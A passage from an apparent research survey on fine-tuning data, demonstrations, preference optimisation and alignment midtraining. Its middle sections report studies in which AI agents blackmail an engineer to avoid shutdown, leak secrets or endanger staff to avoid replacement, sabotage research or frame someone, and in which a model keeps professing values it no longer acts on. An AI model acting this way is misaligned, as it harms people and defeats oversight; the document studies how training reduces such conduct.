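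Random selection may work well partly because a random sample usually covers the whole range of the data. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested five scores that favour difficult examples on three sets of common-sense questions, including Social IQa, which is about people's motives and reactions. Random selection often matched or beat the difficulty scores, although one score did consistently well on Social IQa. The less a subset resembled the full dataset, the worse the trained model performed. Part of that correlation is probably due to size, since larger subsets resemble the full dataset more closely and also give the model more to learn from.

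Pandia and colleagues then grouped similar examples and took one from each group. On the common-sense questions, this did about as well as random selection. The results were mixed on 50,000 demonstrations from Tülu 3, a collection that covers many subjects. A model trained on the 5% chosen by their method scored 62.6 on a test of general knowledge, compared with 61.2 for a random sample and 62.2 for all the data. On a coding test, training on the same 5% gave a score of 31.8, compared with 36.5 for the random sample and 45.9 for all the data.

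*H-MSAE* (2026), another method that combines quality with coverage, chose 50,000 of Tülu 3's 939,000 examples and beat both a random sample and the full collection, so selection can clearly work. But an example that is valuable because it fills a gap loses that value once another example fills the same gap.

### What gives a preference pair its value

The value of a preference pair also depends on the gap in quality between its two answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if both answers were equally likely beforehand to be the better one, a single label provides about 0.72 bits of information when their rewards differ by 3. When the rewards differ by 0.1, annotators choose almost at random and a label provides only 0.002 bits.

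But a large gap does not guarantee a useful pair, because the model may already separate the answers well, or the answers may differ in several ways at once. A more informative pair for the wedding question might be two warm replies of equal length, only one of which recommends a lie.

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) examined these properties in five public DPO datasets, using a reward model to score both answers in every pair. In four of the datasets, the chosen answer scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the remaining pairs may be mislabelled, but the reward model may also have scored some of them wrongly.

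In most pairs in the HelpSteer dataset, the two answers had similar scores. Training Llama 3.1 8B on it raised the average over 14 benchmarks by only 0.35 points, compared with 3.87 for the best dataset, TuluDPO. TuluDPO is also much larger, so the similar scores may not be the main reason for HelpSteer's smaller gain.

A fifth dataset contained only code. Training on it raised the same model's score on a coding test by nearly 13 points and lowered its score on a set of science questions by almost ten. In some of its pairs, both answers had functionally identical code and the chosen one only added commentary, so those pairs rewarded explaining code rather than writing it correctly.

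Djuhera and colleagues next built their own mixture, UltraMix, from all five datasets. They kept only pairs with a well-written prompt, a label the reward model agreed with, and a chosen answer it scored highly enough, and they removed duplicates. The resulting 170,000 pairs gave Llama an average score of 54.16, barely above TuluDPO's 53.96. Because the model was still weak at coding and following instructions, they added 17,000 maths and coding pairs, which raised the average to 55.36. Adding 3,000 pairs on reasoning and information-seeking, whose prompts they had at first rejected as merely average, raised it to 56.04.

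The first 170,000 pairs, which passed the quality filter, added 0.024 points per thousand. The last 3,000, which failed it, added 0.23 per thousand, almost ten times as much, presumably because they supplied something the mixture lacked.

The last addition improved all eight models tested, though by no more than 0.7 points. But the researchers chose what to add after seeing the benchmark results, then used the same benchmarks to judge the improvement. Their main results also include no comparison with a random selection of equal size, so they don't show how much of UltraMix's advantage came from careful selection and how much from combining five sources.

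### When the first examples seem to do nothing

Returns do not always diminish from the start. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to be moderately cautious with money and other resources. Character training teaches a model to behave according to a written description of its personality. Here, each model answered prompts, and training moved its token probabilities towards those of a frozen copy of itself that could see the description.

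Two Qwen models improved early and then levelled off. Two Gemma models, from Google, changed little over roughly the first two million tokens and then improved sharply. If training had stopped before that improvement, the training text would have seemed almost worthless to Gemma. When value is averaged over the full run, the same early tokens are worth well above zero.

The threshold may reflect how many training steps Gemma needed rather than how many different examples, since the prompts came from a fixed set of 960. The test also counted which option a model chose, so a gradual change in its preferences might not have shown until it was large enough to change the choice. The training used neither human demonstrations nor preference pairs, so the figure of two million tokens does not apply to either.

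### Measured values, averages and assertions

Ghorbani and Zou's experiments support claims about individual examples because their models were small enough to retrain many times with records removed. In language models, the effect of a single example is usually too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs. On a test of general knowledge, the 13,500 demonstrations LESS selected beat a random sample by 3.7 points, an average of less than 0.0003 points per demonstration, while repeated runs of the same method varied by about 0.5 points. It would take tens of millions of training runs to detect an effect that small by leaving out one demonstration. So although LESS predicts the value of each example, the tests of its predictions compare sets of hundreds or thousands.

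Many of the best-known figures, including LIMA's 1,000 examples, LESS's 5% and the split that was worth four times as much data, describe whole sets. They give only an example's average value, and the UltraMix and Gemma results show how far the next example's value can be from that average.

The claim that one demonstration is worth many preference labels remains unproven. The budget studies come closest to testing it, but they changed hundreds or thousands of examples at a time. None of these experiments took one partly trained language model and compared the gain from a few more demonstrations with the gain from a few more preference pairs.

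## Do models learn the reasons behind demonstrations or only the surface?

The value of a demonstration depends on which lesson the model takes from it, and one answer usually fits several. Advice to phone a friend and be honest about missing her wedding could teach the model to recommend honesty or to recommend phoning. The training data then leave open which rule the model should follow in new situations, a problem called underspecification. Adding examples helps only if some of them fit one rule and not the others, so even a thousand demonstrations of honest phone calls would not show whether the model should recommend honesty or phoning.

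Developers have tried to close this gap by writing reasons into the demonstrated answers and by first training the model on documents that explain how it should behave. At Anthropic, training on answers that showed ethical reasoning worked far better than training on plain refusals. Results with documents have varied much more.

### When a value and a surface feature coincide

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tied values to surface features. They showed a model 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user who, for example, always preferred an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. Then they swapped the styles and asked which assistant the user would choose. Nine models followed the value only 30% of the time on average, and the style or other surface feature the rest of the time. Telling the models to follow the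 underlying value helped a little, but they still followed it less than half the time.

The examples were in the prompt, so the experiment involved no training. The user's choices fitted both readings equally well, so the models did not make a logical mistake. But they leaned towards the reading that the user cared more about formality, whereas most people would presumably expect someone to care more about harm.

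In 2026, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on AI-written conversations in which the assistant asked for clarification when a request was unclear. Each conversation was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even about "What is 1+1?". The examples were as consistent with always asking as with asking only when necessary.

The team also found that many of its AI-written answers opened by validating the user's feelings. Removing those answers and retraining cut the share of such openings in the model's replies from 26% to 20%, but did not change how often the model, playing a therapist, confirmed a simulated client's delusions. So a model can copy a habit from its examples without any change in its test scores.

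*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) examined how training a model to follow one value changes its behaviour on others, across 66 values. The model's internal activity while applying the values predicted these changes significantly better than written descriptions of the values did. A developer who reads only the descriptions may therefore fail to foresee how training will change other behaviours.

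### Refusals with and without reasons

The most detailed evidence on whether models learn reasons comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving when they act on their own. In the best-known test, an AI agent with access to a company's email learns that an engineer is having an affair and is about to shut it down. *Teaching Claude why* (2026), Anthropic's short account of the research, reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs.

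In the longer version, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the misbehaviour to the fact that nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct had consisted of ordinary chat, without tools such as email. They think that in the unfamiliar setting the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in such stories. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

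Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce misaligned behaviour by fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on demonstrations. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios, each with a tempting but unethical way to reach a goal. They then sampled answers and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI judge confirmed that the assistant had resisted. The effect was small, even though the scenarios closely resembled the tests. The table gives the average rate of misaligned acts in three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

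| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned acts |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals in test-like scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers got the refusals with more reasoning by adding an instruction to the prompt while the model wrote its answers, then deleting it before training. The best instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, avoid deception and work openly within society's rules. In one resulting answer, the model wrote that a performance measure was unfair, but that altering the data would be falsifying records. It chose to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. The assistant resisted temptation in both sets of transcripts, so the difference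 between 15% and 3% came from the rest of the answer. The results were similar when every set contained exactly 8,000 transcripts.

The researchers also tried choosing transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF, but this worked even worse than using the AI judge. They suggest that the preference model, like Claude at the time, was a poor judge of proper conduct in such situations. Preference scores can refine behaviour only where the preference model scores good behaviour above bad.

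### Advice that carried over to action

Training on near-copies of a test can improve the score without fixing the wider problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But it misbehaved much more often in situations far from its training data than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

The advice set was much less like the tests. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round oversight, while the assistant only gives advice. In one transcript, which the researchers chose at random, a security specialist for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, explains that the decision needs people who know the grid, and suggests ways to make approval faster.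 That transcript is roughly 1,000 tokens long, so if it is typical, the 3 million tokens amount to about 3,000 conversations.

Training on this advice reduced misaligned acts as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, which is 28 times as much data. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Even the smaller dataset of conversations would be a lot to write by hand.

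Claude produced the advice set in several steps:

1. It took a section of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how its models should think and behave, and invented a scenario that tested it.
2. It drafted the user's message, then reviewed and rewrote it.
3. It answered the message with an instruction in the prompt to follow the constitution.
4. A fresh copy of Claude compared the whole conversation with the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

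When the researchers skipped rewriting the user's message, the rate of misaligned acts was 2%, within the margin of error. When they skipped the final rewrite of the answer, it was 19%, almost as high as with no added training. The model had written those unrevised answers with the constitution in its prompt, so telling it to follow the principles was not enough to produce good training examples. The gain came from checking and revising the answers, as an editor does with a curated set.

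The final rewrite may have improved more than the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues did not test rewritten answers with the explanations removed, so they can't isolate the effect of explaining. Their result with the test-like scenarios is better evidence, because the assistant chose correctly in both sets of transcripts. But the added instruction could also have changed the assistant's tone and the range of alternatives it considered.

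Training on reasons could help even if the model doesn't understand them deeply. If training makes the model more likely to write out what is at stake before it acts, that text influences the action that follows, even in an unfamiliar scenario. After training on the advice set, one model in the blackmail scenario listed five options, rejected blackmail as a misuse of private information, and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate company decision. These tests can't show whether it learned the principle or only a habit of weighing ethical considerations before it acts.

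The experiments support careful curation of demonstrations, but they do not show any advantage in human authorship, because none of them compared Claude's answers with human answers to the same prompts. Anthropic wrote the constitution and the instructions for generating the data, but Claude wrote the scenarios, the users' messages and the answers, and did the rewriting.

### Documents that explain the intended behaviour

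In synthetic document training, developers train a model on AI-written texts about how it should behave. The texts look like ordinary pretraining data, such as blog posts, podcast transcripts, academic papers and stories, rather than conversations with an assistant. Developers usually do this during midtraining, the stage after pretraining and before the model learns to chat.

Kutasov and colleagues trained a pretrained model on a large set of documents about Claude's constitution, mixed with stories about admirable AIs, then on a small amount of generic chat data. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling at about 350 million tokens. Most of the stories were unrelated to blackmail, and many portrayed an AI handling a difficult conversation calmly.

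The researchers also converted documents into chats in which a user asked about the assistant's values. Models trained on the original documents remembered the constitution better than those trained on the chats, but the difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", so they had not fully taken on the character that the documents described.

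*Model Spec Midtraining*, by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), tested whether training on documents can determine which reason a model learns from demonstrations that fit more than one. A model spec is a developer's written description of intended behaviour. The researchers wrote two specs for a model that prefers cream cheese to cheeses such as Brie. One spec based this preference on affordability and the other on a liking for American culture. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then trained both copies on the same demonstrations of cheese preferences.

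The two copies learned different values. The copy with the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the copy with the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. In both cases, the documents and demonstrations together had a stronger effect than the documents alone.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment as closely as they could on six models. They asked whether the documents strengthened the effect of the demonstrations or merely added an effect of their own. If $T$ is how strongly a model shows the value, the relevant quantity is

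$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{demonstrations only}} - T_{\text{documents only}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

This is zero if the two effects add up, and positive if the documents change what the model learns from the demonstrations. There were 12 comparisons, because each of the six models had two possible values to learn. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five showed no clear effect. In three models, the America documents worked better without the cheese demonstrations than with them. The original result seems to be real for some models and values, but it is small and inconsistent.

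Li and colleagues obtained much larger effects on a practical problem. They wrote a spec that drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence and explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They trained models on documents about the spec, then on single-exchange demonstrations of it. They tested the models as company email agents that discovered they might be replaced and could leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent it. The rate of misaligned acts fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. With demonstrations alone, even ones that included step-by-step reasoning, the rates were 48% and 14%. Baines and colleagues reran the combined training and got 6% and 11%, so this result has held up better than the cheese result.

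The documents also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. With 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many demonstrations to reach the same rate. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth as many when the demonstrations left out step-by-step reasoning, and about a tenth as many when they included it. These figures don't count the documents themselves, and they come from one training run at each size. With many demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents, but both versions' rates were by then too close to zero for the test to distinguish them.

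Li and colleagues started with a spec of five rules, then either explained the values behind them or divided them into more detailed rules, keeping the two versions equally long. Both versions reduced misaligned acts, but explanations were better at preventing the model from twisting its own safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, this kind of reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with detailed rules. Reasons therefore seem to add something, but some of the benefit comes from covering more situations.

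### Whether the effects last

A model usually goes through much more training after it has learned how to behave. To see whether the benefit would survive this, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only generic training. The other three were also trained on constitution documents, and two of those were then trained on good demonstrations. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. According to Anthropic, the versions that were better aligned at the start remained so throughout, both in avoiding misconduct and in acting admirably.

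Those rewards pushed the models in the same direction as the earlier training. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports largely negative results from a different kind of later training. The researchers took a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AIs chose well. They trained a second copy on documents in which the AIs chose badly, and gave a third no such documents. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and similar problems, partly through reinforcement learning.

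On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the three copies ranked in the expected order. On more realistic chat tests, the copy that had read about good AIs and the copy that had read about bad ones mostly scored about the same, and at least as well as the copy that had read neither. In one test of concern for people's well-being, the copy trained on bad examples did best. Average scores on tests with tools did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that documents of either kind may have made the subject of misalignment more prominent to the model. On the blackmail test, however, the good examples helped more, which fits Anthropic's findings.

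The experiments differed in several ways that could explain the disagreement:

| | Spec documents (Li) | Constitution documents (Kutasov) | Fictional choices (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | A spec and the reasons for it | Claude's constitution, plus stories | AIs in scenarios with a good and a bad option |
| Next stage | Demonstrations of the same spec | Generic chat, sometimes with good demonstrations | Examples of reasoning |
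| Reinforcement learning | None | Rewards for harmless behaviour | Rewards for correct answers |
| Main tests | Email agent facing replacement | Blackmail and similar temptations | Multiple choice, chat and tool use |

OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so its model was not trained on the kind of demonstrations that Li and colleagues had to combine with documents to get their best results. But Anthropic's documents reduced blackmail even when followed only by generic chat data, so the missing demonstrations cannot be the whole explanation. The content of the documents may also matter, because OpenAI's documents described fictional AIs in general, not how this particular model should behave.

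OpenAI's documents came from *Alignment Pretraining*, in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. When about 1% of the training text showed AIs behaving well, the models chose the misaligned option 9% of the time instead of 45%. After SFT on 2.15 million conversations and then DPO, the figures were 9% and 34% when the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The effect lasted through far more post-training than most of these studies used. However, the researchers measured it with two-option questions and had generated the documents from many of the same questions, though results were similar on questions for which they had made no documents.

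In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct either on a few thousand documents linking AI assistants with compassion for animals or on a similar number of compassionate answers to questions. An AI judge scored the models on 26 scenarios involving animal welfare. The document-trained model scored 77% and the answer-trained model 40%. After further training on 2,500 ordinary instruction-following examples unrelated to animals, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer significant.

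The original 37-point gap is not a fair comparison of documents and demonstrations, because the document-trained model learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the other from only 0.19 million. The documents were longer, and SFT trains only on the assistant's words. The later training also did not simply erase compassion, since the answer-trained model's score rose by 11 points. Part of the score seems to reflect general skill at answering questions. The study does show that training on a few thousand unrelated examples can remove most of an apparent change in values, at least in one small model.

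Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain why their effect faded while Tice and colleagues' lasted. They added documents to a model that had already learned to chat, whereas Tice and colleagues started before that stage. The amount of text also differed about a thousandfold. Results can also vary between models in the same family. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used documents to teach models that unsafe behaviour belonged only in a specially marked context. This reduced misalignment in a 120-billion-parameter model, but did not work reliably in models with 30 billion or 550 billion parameters.

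For weeks, Google DeepMind's team got no benefit from midtraining on Gemini. Its early models could list the intended traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Midtraining on documents eventually helped on most of the team's four alignment tests, while AI-written demonstrations helped on all four. The team also replaced SFT with a variant of DPO, pairing each good answer with one written without the trait in the prompt. This sometimes gave slightly better results, but training was harder to keep stable.

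### A few examples against millions of tokens

Baines and colleagues put documents and demonstrations in conflict. In their invented world of merchant shipping, a model assigns crews to trading runs. It can follow the Charter, a set of rules for sharing out work that never mentions cost, or it can pick the cheapest crew. They trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents describing one practice or the other. They then trained all the copies on 8,192 demonstrations in which the crew chosen under the Charter was also the cheapest.

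When the Charter's crew was later not the cheapest, each copy mostly followed its documents. The Charter-trained copy chose the Charter's crew 90% of the time, and the profit-trained copy chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. As in the cheese experiment, the documents determined how the models chose in cases the demonstrations hadn't covered.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations (2%) with ones that contradicted the documents. After training on this mix, the Charter-trained copy chose the Charter's crew only 13% of the time, and the profit-trained copy chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. In conversation, the Charter-trained copy still described and endorsed the Charter about as much as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

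Li and colleagues' method was more resistant to opposing demonstrations, but not immune. When 2% of the demonstrations opposed the spec, Qwen2.5's rate of misaligned acts rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a version that had not been trained on the documents. When 20% opposed it, the rate returned to the original model's starting level.

Documents were also a weak substitute for missing demonstrations. Two of the Charter's seven clauses appeared in the documents but never decided a choice in the demonstrations. The documents raised compliance with these clauses from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gain shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. Both models fully learned the clauses that the demonstrations covered, with or without the documents.

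Most of these results come from a single training run in a simple, artificial task, and Baines and colleagues expect that the leading developers have better methods. Even so, the results support part of the claim that examples define behaviour. A curated set does so only as far as its examples distinguish between the possible rules. Examples that rule out an alternative have a strong effect, and 164 of them is only about twice the number that Solaiman and Dennison used to change GPT-3's stance on sensitive subjects. When the examples fit several rules, which one the model learns depends on its earlier training and on what else the answers contain, including reasons.

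A demonstration that fits only one of two possible rules can be more useful than many that fit both. For example, a second wedding question might come from a user whose friend hates phone calls, and the demonstrated answer might be an honest text message. That answer would fit "be honest" but contradict "always recommend a phone call".

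## What does preference optimisation add or undo after demonstrations?

Preference optimisation can improve a behaviour the model learned from demonstrations, extend it to situations the demonstrations never covered, or replace it with something else. Calling this second stage "refinement" describes only the first of these effects.

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, where a program decides whether an answer is right, for instance by running code against tests. In RLHF, the reward is an estimate of what people prefer. Writers often cite results from one method as if they held for the other. But a reward model can make errors that an arithmetic checker can't, and RLHF is also used for answers that no program can check, such as advice about missing a friend's wedding.

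### Preference training on unfamiliar prompts

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO against a reward model built from about 64,000 human comparisons. They also tested instruction-following models that other researchers had trained. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with reference answers.

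RLHF models scored higher than SFT models on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. But a model that starts ahead can stay ahead without generalising any better, so the researchers also measured how much each model's score dropped on unfamiliar prompts. The drops were about equal for RLHF and SFT when the summarisation models moved from Reddit posts to news articles, and similar when the instruction-following models were tested on a mixed set of public prompts. The RLHF model's score dropped much less than the SFT model's only on the hardest test, which used instructions with several steps that build on each other.

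In summarisation, the SFT model could already write the better answers. When the researchers sampled 16 summaries from it and kept the one the reward model scored highest, the selected summaries beat the RLHF model's on both kinds of text. Preference training here was roughly a refinement that made good answers come up at the first attempt. In instruction following, however, the RLHF model beat the best of 16 answers from the SFT model.

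However, RLHF reduced variety. When each model wrote 16 summaries of the same post, the RLHF model's were far more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. A third measure, based on how often summaries contradict each other, showed no real difference. Early tests of the instruction-following models also showed no real difference, possibly because the measures suit short texts.

The formula for the best possible model under RLHF shows why variety would fall. Suppose the SFT model gives two answers equally often, and one has a reward 0.1 higher. Annotators would pick the higher-reward answer only 52.5% of the time, but with $\beta$ at 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the best possible model gives it 88% of the time. The KL penalty does little to prevent this, since dropping one of the two answers entirely adds only 0.69 to the KL divergence, or 0.035 after multiplying by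 $\beta$.

When the researchers strengthened the penalty, quality and variety both fell, though by the same formula variety should have recovered. They don't know whether the trade-off is inherent in RLHF or a fault of current methods.

### Card games and street directions

The best-known claim that reinforcement learning generalises better comes from a study with checkable rewards, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). It used two tasks, combining the values of four playing cards to make 24 and following walking directions through city streets. Starting from an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had some SFT, the researchers continued with either more SFT or PPO, using equal compute, and then tested the results on altered versions of the tasks.

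| Task | Change from training | Start | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | Face cards count as 11, 12 and 13, not 10 | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images | The same | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions as text | "Left" and "right" replace compass points | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Directions with images | The same | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images | Red suits, not black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
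| Directions with images | Cities worldwide, not New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

For the change from compass points, the figures give accuracy per step.

The prompt always stated the current rule, so the model only had to follow it. During training, the rewards were as ambiguous as the demonstrations, because a model that ignored the prompt and always counted a king as 10 would have scored full marks. The two methods led to different behaviour despite this shared ambiguity.

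The title is still too strong. Much of the gain from reinforcement learning depended on letting the model revise its answers after a checker responded to them. With one check per problem, the score under the changed card rule rose by 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points with ten checks and the same amount of computing. Without earlier SFT, every reinforcement learning run on the card game failed, because the original model rambled and the checker could not find an answer to reward. Reinforcement learning also could not restore performance under the changed rule when it started from a model with far too much SFT.

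The weakness may lie in how SFT weights each token rather than in demonstrations themselves, as Wu, Zhou and colleagues later suggested in *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025). Written as a form of reinforcement learning, SFT gives a demonstrated token a reward of one divided by its current probability. A token at 50% gets a weight of 2 and a token at 1% gets a weight of 100, so a few improbable words can dominate an update. Changing one line of code to cancel this weighting improved results on several hard benchmarks in mathematics, code and images. The drawback is that the model learns less from words to which it assigns a low probability, and supplying unlikely answers is one of the main reasons to use demonstrations.

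*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes an explanation based on the training data. Working with models that handle images and text, the researchers filtered the SFT examples to narrow the gap in generalisation between SFT and RL.

### Forgetting

Fine-tuning on a new task can damage abilities the model already had. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) compared SFT with on-policy reinforcement learning that rewarded only success, on language and robotics tasks. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten less. How much a model forgot depended closely on how far its answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence.

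When a task has many acceptable answers, reinforcement learning tends to settle on ones close to what the model already produced, while SFT moves the model towards the demonstrations, however far they are from its earlier answers. In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, SFT on labels that were all correct but as close as possible to the original model's own answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore came from the answers used in training, and suitable demonstrations could provide it too.

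*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces the damage from SFT to tokens where the model is confident of one word and the demonstration contains another. Giving these tokens less weight reduces the harm. *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT as shifting a model's token probabilities broadly and reinforcement learning as making fine, selective changes. In that sense, reinforcement learning can be called refinement, though even a selective change can make a large difference to the user if it replaces an opening "Yes" with "I can't".

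A model can forget less and still lose variety in its answers. For example, it can keep its ability to write code while giving nearly the same wedding advice every time.

### When to stop training on demonstrations

Developers usually begin reinforcement learning from the highest-scoring SFT checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), but several studies from 2026 found that this can be a poor choice. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, found that a model can drift too far from its pretrained version before it shows the usual signs of overfitting. In their experiments on mathematical reasoning, the checkpoints with the most varied output consistently led to the best results after reinforcement learning. They recommend tracking variety during SFT with entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over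 many tokens, and self-BLEU, which measures how much its answers overlap in wording. They also modified the SFT loss to limit drift while the model learns new patterns.

The mechanism is easiest to see in GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score. If each of $g$ answers passes with probability $p$, the average variance of the scores within a group is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

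With eight answers, more than half of all groups contain only failures once $p$ drops below 8.3%. At 2%, about 85% do.

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 5,000 problems and saved copies after one to 5.8 passes through the data. Longer SFT raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 15.1% to 18.7%, while entropy fell by almost half. They then ran the same reinforcement learning on each copy. The share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts peaked at 80.6% for the copy with the least SFT and 48.1% for the copy with the most. In one run, first-attempt success for the copy with the most SFT fell to 2% by step 200, a rate so low that GRPO has almost nothing to learn from. Adding a KL penalty did not fix this.

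Those peaks come from 20 attempts at each of 40 problems. A more thorough evaluation, with 128 attempts per problem, found a much smaller gap after reinforcement learning, 59.7% against 55.3%. Every Qwen copy had also got worse at solving problems within ten attempts. A larger DeepSeek model, which solved at least 35% of problems at the first attempt before reinforcement learning, showed no reversal. Long SFT seems risky mainly when the model still usually fails to solve the problems.

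Reinforcement learning can fail after too little SFT as well as too much. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model eventually collapsed when it followed either one pass of SFT or 16, even though 16 passes gave a higher first-attempt score than eight. The choice of examples also matters. According to *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2026), training on short examples can raise a model's score after SFT but often leads to worse results after reinforcement learning than training on examples of varied length. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch between the demonstrations and the model's own outputs, and corrects for it by reweighting the SFT loss. This raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts on a school mathematics competition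 by up to 30 points.

Not every study finds a reversal. In *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025), more SFT reduced the gain from reinforcement learning, but models that were stronger before reinforcement learning were still stronger after it. All of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. The argument should apply to preferences too, since an annotator shown two nearly identical replies about the wedding has little basis for preferring one, but these studies did not test that.

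### Rankings that change with model size

The value of preference optimisation relative to demonstrations can also depend on the model. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes with eight methods, keeping the code and training settings the same as far as possible. SFT used the correct solutions to GSM8K's school maths problems, and the preference methods used pairs of the models' own attempts. One preference method, SimPO, is a relative of DPO that has no reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token.

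| Accuracy on GSM8K | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| On-policy RL | 58.0% | not run |

At 7 billion parameters, SimPO went from worst to best, and SFT fell from well ahead of DPO to well behind it. Li attributes the reversal to scale. A difference in training could also explain it, because only a small set of added weights was trained in the 7-billion-parameter models, unlike in the smaller ones, but that difference had hardly any effect at 3 billion parameters.

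Answer format accounts for most of the gap at the larger size. The main score counts an answer only if it appears in the expected layout. Extracting answers more leniently raises SFT's score by 3.9 points, to about 80.3%, and lowers SimPO's by 4.9, to about 80.9%. Every model had already been through its developer's instruction training before the experiment, so the SFT here was a second round of demonstrations. The larger model may have had little to learn from short textbook solutions to problems it could mostly solve.

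The differences between methods almost disappeared on tasks other than the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K, but only 0.54 on a harder mathematics test and 0.47 on general reasoning. Li also compared 20 versions of the DPO loss, and none was significantly better than the original. The study is a good reason not to assume that a ranking of methods on one model will hold for another, but it doesn't establish that preference optimisation overtakes training on demonstrations as models grow.

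### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Training a language model against a reward model for too long leads to over-optimisation, in which the predicted reward keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls. The Atari agents that exploited a frozen reward model were an early case.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so a large reward model played the part of the human judge. The researchers used its choices to train smaller reward models, optimised a language model against one of those, and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept climbing. The large model's score rose and then fell, roughly following

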